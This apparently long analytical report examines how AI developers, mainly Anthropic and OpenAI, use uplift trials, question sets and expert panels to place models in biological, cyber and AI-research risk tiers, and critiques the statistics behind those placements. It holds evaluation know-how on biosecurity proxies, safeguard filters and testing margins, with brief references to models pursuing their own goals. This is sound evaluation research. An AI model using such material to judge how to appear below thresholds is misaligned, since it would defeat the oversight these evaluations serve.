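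The rewording specifies what to measure but not how. AI progress has no agreed unit, and a doubling on one benchmark may not be a doubling on another. METR's time horizons do have a clear unit, but Fithian found that they rise more easily over some parts of the scale than others. A company could also speed up by hiring people or buying computers, so evaluators would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's contribution. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is similarly hard to check. SaferAI quotes it as requiring a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must first decide what counts as a generational improvement.

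Anthropic's first policy set a clear figure for its safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale, but nobody could show whether the company had met it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

Estimates of actual harm are even less certain. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that an accidental laboratory release could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The upper figure is about 23 times the lower, and critics dispute the assumptions behind both. A developer that set a threshold at one such pandemic every 2,000 years could not tell from this estimate whether the risk was above or below it.

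### The case for judgement

Developers have some good reasons not to define tiers by a fixed score. A test can become obsolete or turn out to be easier than its designers thought. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the expert average on Anthropic's virology questions, but that doesn't show that it could guide a novice through a long project. If the score alone decided the tier, developers would have to act on a result that measures only a small part of the relevant ability. A fixed score also can't account for a new tool or an unexpected failure that specialists notice during testing.

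Developers can defend their judgement more easily if they make most of their choices before they see the results. Even if they can't say exactly how much uplift is too much, they can specify the task, the person who receives the help and the tools that person would otherwise use. They can also describe example results that would and would not count as crossing the threshold. Two evaluators might still disagree about a difficult case, but not because one assumed a novice with 2021 tools and the other an expert with 2026 tools.

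Jackson and colleagues want developers to replace yes-or-no thresholds with probabilities. They propose Bayesian networks, which link variables such as the quality of a model's output, the skill of an attacker and the chance of harm. Experts and existing data supply the initial probabilities, and new test results update these probabilities throughout the network. Each expert estimate would count as a certain number of observations, with a higher number for estimates the experts were more confident in.

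Two evaluators who began with different estimates could still reach different conclusions from the same scores. They could at least see which estimate caused the disagreement and collect evidence about it. But the network would only calculate a risk, and someone would still have to decide how much risk was too much.

The companies that currently make this decision have a commercial interest in the answer. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts thought third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. On some criteria, SaferAI gives companies credit for outside audits even when their written commitments are loose, because an auditor can check how a company uses its discretion.

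## How well uplift trials and expert panels stand in for real-world risk

Even with a precise score and a clear threshold, a test measures only a proxy for the harm that the threshold describes. Developers rely on proxies because nobody can safely test the harmful task itself, and biological attacks are too rare to estimate a success rate from past cases. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift.

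Each substitute leaves out a different part of the problem.

| Substitute | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge and short reasoning | Whether a person can get the right answer from the model, recognise it and act on it |
| Agentic design tasks | Whether the model can finish a long piece of work on a computer | Physical work and the people who would do it |
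| Plan-writing trials | How much the model improves a person's written plan | Hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people can carry out safe procedures | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project |
| Expert ratings | How useful the model seems to specialists | Any direct observation of success |

These omissions can bias a result in either direction. A written test can overstate the danger, because a plan that looks good on paper may fail in the laboratory. A trial can understate the danger, because a volunteer who goes home after four hours may get less out of a model than someone determined to cause harm. Incomplete elicitation mostly makes scores too low, so a developer can allow for it by adding a margin on one side, but the gap between a proxy test and real harm has no known direction.

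### Question sets that no longer separate the tiers

A test is saturated when models score too well for it to help tell them apart. Anthropic already considered its virology questions saturated in May 2025, because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the pass mark, the experts' average of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Mythos 5.1 all beat it too. Yet Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was below its lower threshold for biological weapons, could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it, and now treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the equivalent threshold. The pass mark therefore no longer helps to place models, though the questions may still rank them roughly, since Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 leaves room for improvement.

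Raising the threshold would help only if someone knew which score means a model can give dangerous help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that biology novices who took the test with the aid of models scored 28%, slightly above the experts, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. Part of that gap may exist because the latest models are newer than those the novices used, but the novices may also have failed to get good answers from the models or to recognise them, so a model's own score is an uncertain guide to what a novice could do with it.

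Question sets for the upper tier have a similar problem. For Opus 4, Anthropic used questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms as weak evidence about novel weapons. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote them, expected human experts to score about 10%, but Sonnet 3.7 had already averaged 41%. Anthropic did not know what score should count as a pass, so it checked whether the new model did much better than the old one. It warned that a model could cross an important threshold unnoticed through a series of gradual gains. Opus 4 averaged 45%, give or take 8 points, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large increase.

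Other tests still leave room for higher scores but are unreliable for different reasons. Anthropic also used 33 questions about biological weapons, which outside experts graded by hand. It would have considered the threshold reached if a model matched or beat human experts on more than 80% of them. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Anthropic now plans to retire its test on screening DNA orders because the automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not produce a working virus.

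Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announces the company's rewritten policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in assessing biological risk. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

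Trials with human participants can provide some of the missing evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with hands-on biology relevant to making a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

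The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

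Hong and colleagues specified in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant uplift, but its result was compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

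Models may have helped with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A test that counts only finished work can miss such partial progress, which might matter if participants had more time.

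Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the AI models helped at all was 85.5%.

An uplift of 1.42 on one task does not imply the same uplift for a whole project. If a project had three such tasks and success at each was independent, the uplifts would multiply to about 2.9. But the pooled model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Evaluators can't just multiply the results of separate tests, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, and an AI model that helps with one step may be useless at the next.

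The trial was also better at detecting large effects than small ones. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because only 6.6% of the internet group did, the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If models had raised the success rate fivefold, to 33%, a trial of this size would have had about a 99% chance of finding a significant difference.

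Anthropic helped to pay for this trial. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) announced that the company was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues name the Forum and Sentinel Bio as funders, and Anthropic's announcement of its rewritten policy links to their paper as the trial it supported. The funders advised on parts of the design but did not control it.

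Earlier laboratory studies were even less informative. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no sign of uplift, but everyone, including those without a model, did surprisingly well on the basic procedures, so the trial could not have shown much improvement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), supported by Los Alamos National Laboratory, used versions of ChatGPT. Hong and colleagues say that previous hands-on studies were rare, and that they were short, had at most ten participants, or both.

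### Why so few novices finished

What the trial implies about newer models depends on why the participants failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually gain by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, which fits the idea that watching a technique can be more useful than reading about it. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge.

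Bad advice was another barrier, alongside a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report on an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models in the trial often gave incorrect advice, such as the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial with the newer models could therefore find more uplift, though better advice would not necessarily help participants finish more of the work.

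The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image to a model, even though many laboratory problems are visible. They had only four hours of training in using models. However, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Poor use of the model is partly realistic when the threshold concerns beginners, but a malicious beginner could practise for longer than these volunteers did.

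Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They draw on their own laboratory experience and that of their colleagues. Many beginners succeeded at growing cells, which gives the argument some support. But only nine of 153 people completed all three core tasks, which counts against applying the argument to a whole project, at least for beginners with eight weeks and the models of mid-2025.

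### Locating a model between twofold and fivefold uplift

Suppose a framework had tier boundaries at twofold and fivefold uplift. The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues would place mid-2025 models in the lowest tier, but its interval extends past the twofold boundary. The trial could therefore rule out the highest tier for a typical task, but not the middle one.

A model in the middle tier would be harder to place. Uplift is a ratio, so the centre of that tier is the square root of the product of its boundaries, 2 and 5, or about 3.2. Even if the estimate fell exactly there, an interval with the same relative width as Hong and colleagues' would run from about 1.7 to 5.95 and cross both boundaries. By the width formula for a tier with two boundaries, the trial's error is too large for this tier.

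By simple square-root scaling, it would take roughly 290 participants to narrow the interval to the width of the tier, and the interval would then fit inside the tier only if the estimate fell in the exact centre. Narrowing it to half the tier's width would take roughly 1,165 participants, nearly eight times as many as in the trial. The interval would then run from 2.5 to 4.0 for an estimate in the centre, and would stay inside the tier for any estimate in the tier's middle half.

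These numbers are probably optimistic. The interval for a typical task also reflects differences between tasks, and recruiting more people for the same five tasks would not remove that uncertainty. Evaluators would also need more tasks, and each might take several weeks and need its own equipment and assessment.

### Plans for acquiring a weapon

Plan-writing trials are quicker because they require no laboratory work. For the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

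The internet group averaged 25% (±13 points), people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (±11), and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13). Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as keeping the risk acceptable, and an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, as creating significant additional risk.

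Opus 4's result was just below the lower of these two figures. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. With such small groups, one or two unusually good or bad plans could make that difference. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not reach the threshold, but that Opus 4's result was too close to rule out that Opus 4 did.

Opus 4's uplift ratio is quite uncertain. If the stated margins are standard deviations among the nine people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% margins for the averages, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include Anthropic's limit of 2.8. The data separate Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 more clearly than they show which side of the limit Opus 4 is on.

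A more basic problem with the upper limit is that this trial could not have produced either figure that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. The internet group averaged 25%, so even a model that produced perfect plans would have raised the score only fourfold. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, it could not have exceeded 0.75.

It is also unclear how improving a written plan affects the chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, even in the group with Opus 4. A plan could score 63% and still fail completely, because a project may need every important step to work. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations but used similar uplift limits anyway to be conservative.

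Anthropic's laboratory and plan-writing results differ partly because they measure different things. In the summer of 2025, people with access to Opus 4 and other leading models were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than people without them. A few months earlier, people with Opus 4 had written plans that scored more than twice as high as those of people without it. Both results could be accurate, in which case the boundary a model appears to cross would depend on which proxy the evaluator trusted.

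### Expert ratings of Mythos 5.1

Specialists can judge parts of a project that nobody can safely carry out, and they can test a new model within days. For Mythos 5.1, specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated each scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3 and the model's uplift. Anthropic based its CB-2 decision partly on the uplift ratings, though they came from small panels.

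Two of the three chemists gave verdicts equivalent to a 3 and one gave a 0, so the median is 3 and the mean is 2. If the three were a random sample of qualified chemists, a 95% interval for the average rating would cover the whole scale from 0 to 4. The disagreement could come from differences in the chemists' standards, their skill at using the model or the scenarios they chose, and three ratings are too few to separate these explanations.

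Ratings may also be too coarse to track progress, because a one-point change covers a wide range of ability. To compare models, each rater has to remember how useful the earlier one seemed. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equal or worse, although Anthropic judged that it had made modest gains. Perhaps the gains did not matter for these scenarios, or perhaps the biologists' expectations had risen.

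Experts who use the model during a test also affect the results. Specialists rated the scenarios they produced with Mythos 5.1 as largely feasible, but they had guided the model. It gave optimistic plans, underestimated practical obstacles and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Users who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. CB-2 concerns a team without a world-leading specialist, so a plan that such a specialist helped correct may overstate what the team could achieve.

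Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a novel or enhanced agent with substantial help from the model. Raters found the resulting plans only marginally feasible because the procedures and practical arrangements had gaps. This supports Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2, but the fellows are only a partial comparison for a well-funded team, which could take longer and recruit people with complementary skills.

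The outside reviewers who agreed with Anthropic's conclusion were still concerned that too few experts had supplied the ratings behind it. They estimated that there might be fewer than ten in total and urged Anthropic to recruit more. They also wanted an independent organisation with access to the unpublished evidence to check the chemical and biological assessment. A larger panel would reduce the effect of one unusual rating but would not remove a bias that all the experts shared, such as a tendency to judge the model by mistakes that only specialists notice.

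### Generalists and specialists in a tabletop exercise

Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, run with Frontier Design Group, tested more directly whether a model could make up for missing expertise. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists. The best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. The specialists' small advantage came from noticing technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

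This result appears to fit CB-2 better than the experts' ratings do, because CB-2 is about replacing scarce expertise. But the exercise, with two specialist and three generalist teams, was too small to establish a difference between the two groups. If the groups were equally able, all ten possible orderings of specialist and generalist teams would be equally likely, and the specialists would take the top two places 10% of the time. Even that result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the specialists' failure to finish clearly ahead is weak evidence that the groups were equal.

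Every team also had a model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model helped. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it, but none of them attempted the task that way. Designing a crop defence on paper also leaves out the practical work of developing a weapon, and a plant-disease specialist is not necessarily one of the world's leading experts. The exercise suggests that a model can narrow an expertise gap in planning, but it cannot show whether a model can replace the rare person described in CB-2 for a whole project.

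### Designing trials for a safety decision

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that a trial compare three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition helps show whether participants added anything to the model's answers or merely passed them on. This matters for Anthropic's plan-writing trial, where a participant could in principle have submitted a plan written almost entirely by Claude.

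They also warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a small trial can miss a large effect. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and then test whether the data exclude an effect of that size. When only an increase in danger matters, the upper end of the interval must be below that size. For the core laboratory tasks, the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval was 2.62, which excludes a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one.

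*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines that draw on fields such as medicine, economics and psychology. They include stating which people, tasks and models the findings apply to, and reporting the size of an effect with an interval. For novel claims that AI caused an effect, the guidelines allow only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%.

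That stricter standard is not well suited to a safety decision because it mainly reduces the risk of reporting a nonexistent effect. Vaccaro and colleagues' 95% standard for detection reduces the risk of missing a real one. Meeting both standards takes more participants. The next table gives approximate numbers for two-sided tests if 6.6% of people succeed without a model, as in Hong and colleagues' internet group.

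| Uplift to detect | People per group, 5% false alarms | People per group, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (6.6% to 33%) | 53 | 81 |
| Twofold (6.6% to 13.2%) | 530 | 800 |

Hong and colleagues had enough participants to meet Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation for detecting a fivefold effect at the usual 5% significance level, but they would have needed about seven times as many for a twofold effect. These sample sizes are for detecting that a model provides some uplift. Showing that the uplift is between twofold and fivefold would require more participants.

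A large sample also doesn't correct for a badly chosen task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar tasks are and checking whether performance on a safe task predicts performance on others like it. Their example of strong prediction is a safe task that explains more than a quarter of the variation in results on new tasks, which could leave almost three-quarters unexplained. Researchers also can't test the prediction on the harmful task, so they would have to assume that the relationship holds beyond the safe tasks they compared.

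### Results that arrive after newer models

Human trials take so long that developers often release stronger models before the results appear. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during Hong and colleagues' trial, and the participants with model access received both. The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later. Anthropic gives the time such trials take as one reason the evidence on biological risk remains ambiguous.

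Adding new models during a trial keeps participants' tools closer to what real users have, but makes the result harder to interpret. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the study, so its effect is mixed with the effects of older models. The 2026 guidelines recommend fixing the model version. This gives a clear result for one model, but that model may be out of date before anyone can use the result.

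The delay matters less if a trial finds substantial uplift, because a stronger successor will usually provide at least as much. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear uplift, so its result may be accurate for the models its participants used but weak evidence about whether Mythos 5.1 could help a beginner.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using earlier trials to estimate how the two are related. Developers could then run new trials only as spot checks or when a model's predicted uplift is too high. The idea is sensible, but researchers have few comparable trials to base the estimate on, and scores on saturated benchmarks barely change as models improve. The laboratory trial also suggests that a model can score well on benchmarks yet provide little or no measurable uplift, so predictions based on those scores could be far off.

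Expert panels are faster than laboratory trials, but the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 thought that even panels might become impractical as models improve more quickly and developers have less time to test each one. The reviewers asked developers to build new automated tests for the main obstacles to a novel weapon. As far as they knew, Anthropic had not introduced such a test for CB-2 since May 2026.

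## Placing a model in the higher tier because it cannot be ruled out

When tests can't show which side of a boundary a model is on, the developer still has to choose safeguards for it. The developer can make a precautionary placement, which means treating the model as in the higher tier because the evidence can't rule that tier out. This doesn't require evidence that the model can do what the threshold describes, as a finding that it has crossed the threshold would.

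A developer may place a model in the higher tier because it found that the model has the capability, or because it could not rule the capability out. These are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same safeguards. Anthropic writes in the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. Later in the document, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it. Someone who read only the summary would take a precautionary placement as a finding that the model has the capability.

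The difference between reaching a tier and being treated as if it had been reached can also affect a developer's other promises. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the model's stricter safeguards as "a precautionary and provisional action". A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether this wording meant that the company had technically not broken an earlier commitment. If a promise takes effect only when a model reaches a tier, a developer that merely treats the model as if it had reached the tier can argue that the promise doesn't apply yet.

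### The size of a safety margin

A developer can also build precaution into its tests by leaving a safety margin between the score that triggers action and the capability it fears. Under its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of the scale of its training, grew fourfold. To leave a margin, the company aimed to design tests that a model would pass at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the feared capability would appear. If a model narrowly failed the tests, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next round, and it would still need about 1.5 times as much to reach that capability.

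Anthropic justified the sixfold margin by the interval between tests, which left only a factor of 1.5 to cover random error, incomplete elicitation and everything else. In October 2024, it admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin. It also disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. At the same time, it extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. By Anthropic's 2023 reasoning, a longer interval would require a larger margin, because models have more time to improve between tests.

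By May 2025, Anthropic was describing its rule without a number. A model needed stricter safeguards if it had reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one, a distance the company did not specify.

Anthropic is also somewhat cautious in how it combines results. It tests several snapshots of each model, saved at different points in training, and some do better in biology while others do better in cybersecurity. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic included the scores achieved by any snapshot in its final assessment. This makes Anthropic less likely to miss an ability because one snapshot is weak, but how much safety margin it adds is unknown, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck.

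Like Anthropic's 2023 buffer, Google DeepMind's early pass marks are meant to leave time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. The faster models improve, the earlier the pass marks need to be. On the invented test with boundaries at 40 and 60, suppose that scores rise by 2 points a month, tests run every three months and new safeguards take four months to build. The pass mark would have to be 14 points below the boundary to cover those seven months. Allowing for a standard error of 4 would add about 6.6 points, making the total 20.6, slightly more than the width of the middle tier. The warning for the upper boundary would therefore come at about the time a model entered the middle tier.

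The European Union's code of practice requires developers to define a tier that the model has not reached. A developer that placed a model in its highest tier as a precaution would therefore presumably have to define a higher tier.

### Claude Opus 4 and the lower boundary

The table shows how Anthropic decided five close cases. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 were the forerunners of CB-1 and CB-2, and AI R&D-4 was a threshold for automating AI research.

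| Model | Threshold | Anthropic's conclusion | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN-3 | Not ruled out | ASL-3, which Anthropic could later withdraw |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4 | Not crossed, though increasingly difficult to rule out | ASL-3, plus a report that AI R&D-4 would have required |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-1 | Treated as crossed by default | ASL-3 |
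| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | CB-2 | Not crossed, but near the border | Extra limits on biology research; security still at ASL-3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | CB-2 | Not crossed, with some uncertainty | The same extra limits as for Mythos 5 |

Anthropic decided to give Opus 4 stricter safeguards before it had finished testing the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company made this decision after releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and planned to apply the safeguards even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below CBRN-3 for baseline safeguards, but had noticed some improvement on proxy tests. It wanted the stricter safeguards ready before a model required them, and expected to need time to improve them.

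The test results then gave Anthropic a reason to go ahead with ASL-3 safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic used real-time filters that block help with biological weapons, monitoring, rewards for people who report serious flaws in the filters, and more than 100 security controls. It was still studying whether the model needed these safeguards and reserved the right to remove them. At the same time, it ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, as its policy required.

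This provisional treatment became the default for later models. By June 2026, Anthropic was classifying Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had "compelling evidence to the contrary". Mythos 5 kept this classification despite scoring 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, below the 0.80 threshold that Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 had both passed. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the grading rewarded, and did not consider it a real decline in ability.

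Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 because it was generally more capable than earlier models that had received the same treatment. This reasoning is sound, since if the company can't rule out a threshold for a weaker model, it can't do so for a stronger one without new evidence. But it only extends the original doubt to the new model, and doesn't show that any of these models has crossed the threshold. Anthropic uses the opposite inference for automated AI research. Once it had ruled out that threshold for Mythos Preview, it could also rule it out for the less capable Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

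Precautionary placement also gives a developer less reason to determine whether a model belongs in the higher tier. Anthropic writes in its system cards that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of scarce experts' time, but as a result the company may never find out whether Opus 4 needed its safeguards.

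### Claude Opus 4.6 and the older upper thresholds

Anthropic treated doubt differently at the thresholds above ASL-3. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them.

Under the 2023 policy, a model that passed the early tests would have triggered a pause unless the stricter safeguards were ready. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead relied mainly on its staff's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks. None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, even with the tools available in the near future. That conclusion may well have been right, because the benchmark tasks were much shorter than a researcher's real projects. But the safety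 margin no longer served its original purpose, because when a model used it up, Anthropic examined the model more closely instead of placing it in a higher tier.

The survey was also limited evidence. If the 16 people were a random sample of Anthropic's staff, the formula used for repeated test failures implies that as many as 17% of all staff could still have thought the model capable of the job. As colleagues, the 16 may also share blind spots.

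Anthropic supplemented this judgement with written risk reports. Its policy required a written case for any model that crossed AI R&D-4. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report meeting this standard for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6.

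This was practical because Anthropic now only had to decide whether a model was stronger than Opus 4.5, which is usually much easier than deciding whether it had crossed a threshold that Anthropic could barely measure. The precaution was also relatively undemanding, since writing a report is far less disruptive than delaying a release.

### Claude Mythos 5 and CB-2

Mythos 5 came closer to an upper threshold, CB-2. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

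Anthropic's strongest evidence for CB-2 came from its crop-disease exercise. Two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that included plant disease specialists. Each two-person team finished in 16 hours with Mythos 5, and graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Experts also called Mythos 5 the strongest model they had tested, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

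However, the model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic gave less weight to the impressive test results because AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks, and getting the best science out of a model still takes considerable expertise.

The crop-disease result did not repeat when Anthropic ran the exercise again with Mythos 5.1, which it considers modestly more capable. This time, the specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists. Chance could explain much of this reversal. If all six teams in the first exercise had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. A developer that moved a model up a tier because of the first exercise alone might have moved its stronger successor back down after the second.

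Anthropic also could not test whether the biological designs produced with Mythos 5 would work. It listed this among the limitations that counted against CB-2, as one that made the model's other weaknesses worse. But an untested design might work or fail, so the lack of a test leaves the model's capability uncertain and is not evidence that it falls short. At the lower boundary, Anthropic treats similar uncertainty as a reason to place a model in the higher tier.

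The verdict on Mythos 5 also depended heavily on the new wording of the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic revised on May 26, 2026, two weeks before it published the model's system card. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. If the older wording focused on assistance to expert-backed teams, as ConductAtlas recorded, there would have been a good case that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording because of Mythos 5.

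### Safeguards that follow the doubt

Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 but added safeguards because it was concerned about how close the model was to that tier. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that restrict advanced biology research. When a filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. Vetted scientists can apply for access to the unrestricted abilities.

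Anthropic used the same expanded safeguards for Mythos 5.1, but not for Claude Opus 5, which it considers weaker. This creates an unofficial middle level for models that are formally CB-1 but more widely restricted than other CB-1 models. Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2 don't clearly show where this level begins. Anthropic calls Opus 5 the previous best model on the RNA task, and Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in two of the five versions of a task on predicting the properties of viral proteins. Anthropic must have relied on other evidence when it decided to restrict Mythos 5.1 more than Opus 5.

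The formal tier may make little difference to an ordinary user. GovAI noted that CB-1 and CB-2 have the same minimum protections, and Anthropic extended them to more uses for Mythos 5 without placing it in CB-2. But Anthropic says it did this voluntarily, so it may be freer to relax these protections than if it had placed the model in CB-2.

Anthropic responded to the doubt by adding filters, which it could do quickly, but it kept its security against theft at ASL-3. The much harder work of defending against states remained unfinished. Anthropic believed that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing its files, but it did not think that states were making this a priority. It still assessed the risk from novel weapons as higher than for any previous model, though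 low.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI raised the possibility that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest tier, in cybersecurity, though it did not yet have proof. Twenty-five days later, on September 1, it found that Astra was Critical.

Evidence could settle this case partly because cyberattacks are easier to test than biological weapons. Testers can safely let a model attack an isolated copy of a computer system and see whether it gets in. It also helped that the evidence had to show Astra had the capability, which is easier than showing that a model lacks one. Astra may also have been well past the threshold, which would have made the vague word "many" in OpenAI's definition matter less.

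If Astra had failed the same tests, OpenAI might still have been unable to rule out Critical. The case shows that tests can confirm a model has crossed an upper boundary, at least in cybersecurity, but not that they could have ruled out the higher tier for a model just below that boundary in the same 25 days.

### Why the upper boundary needs more evidence

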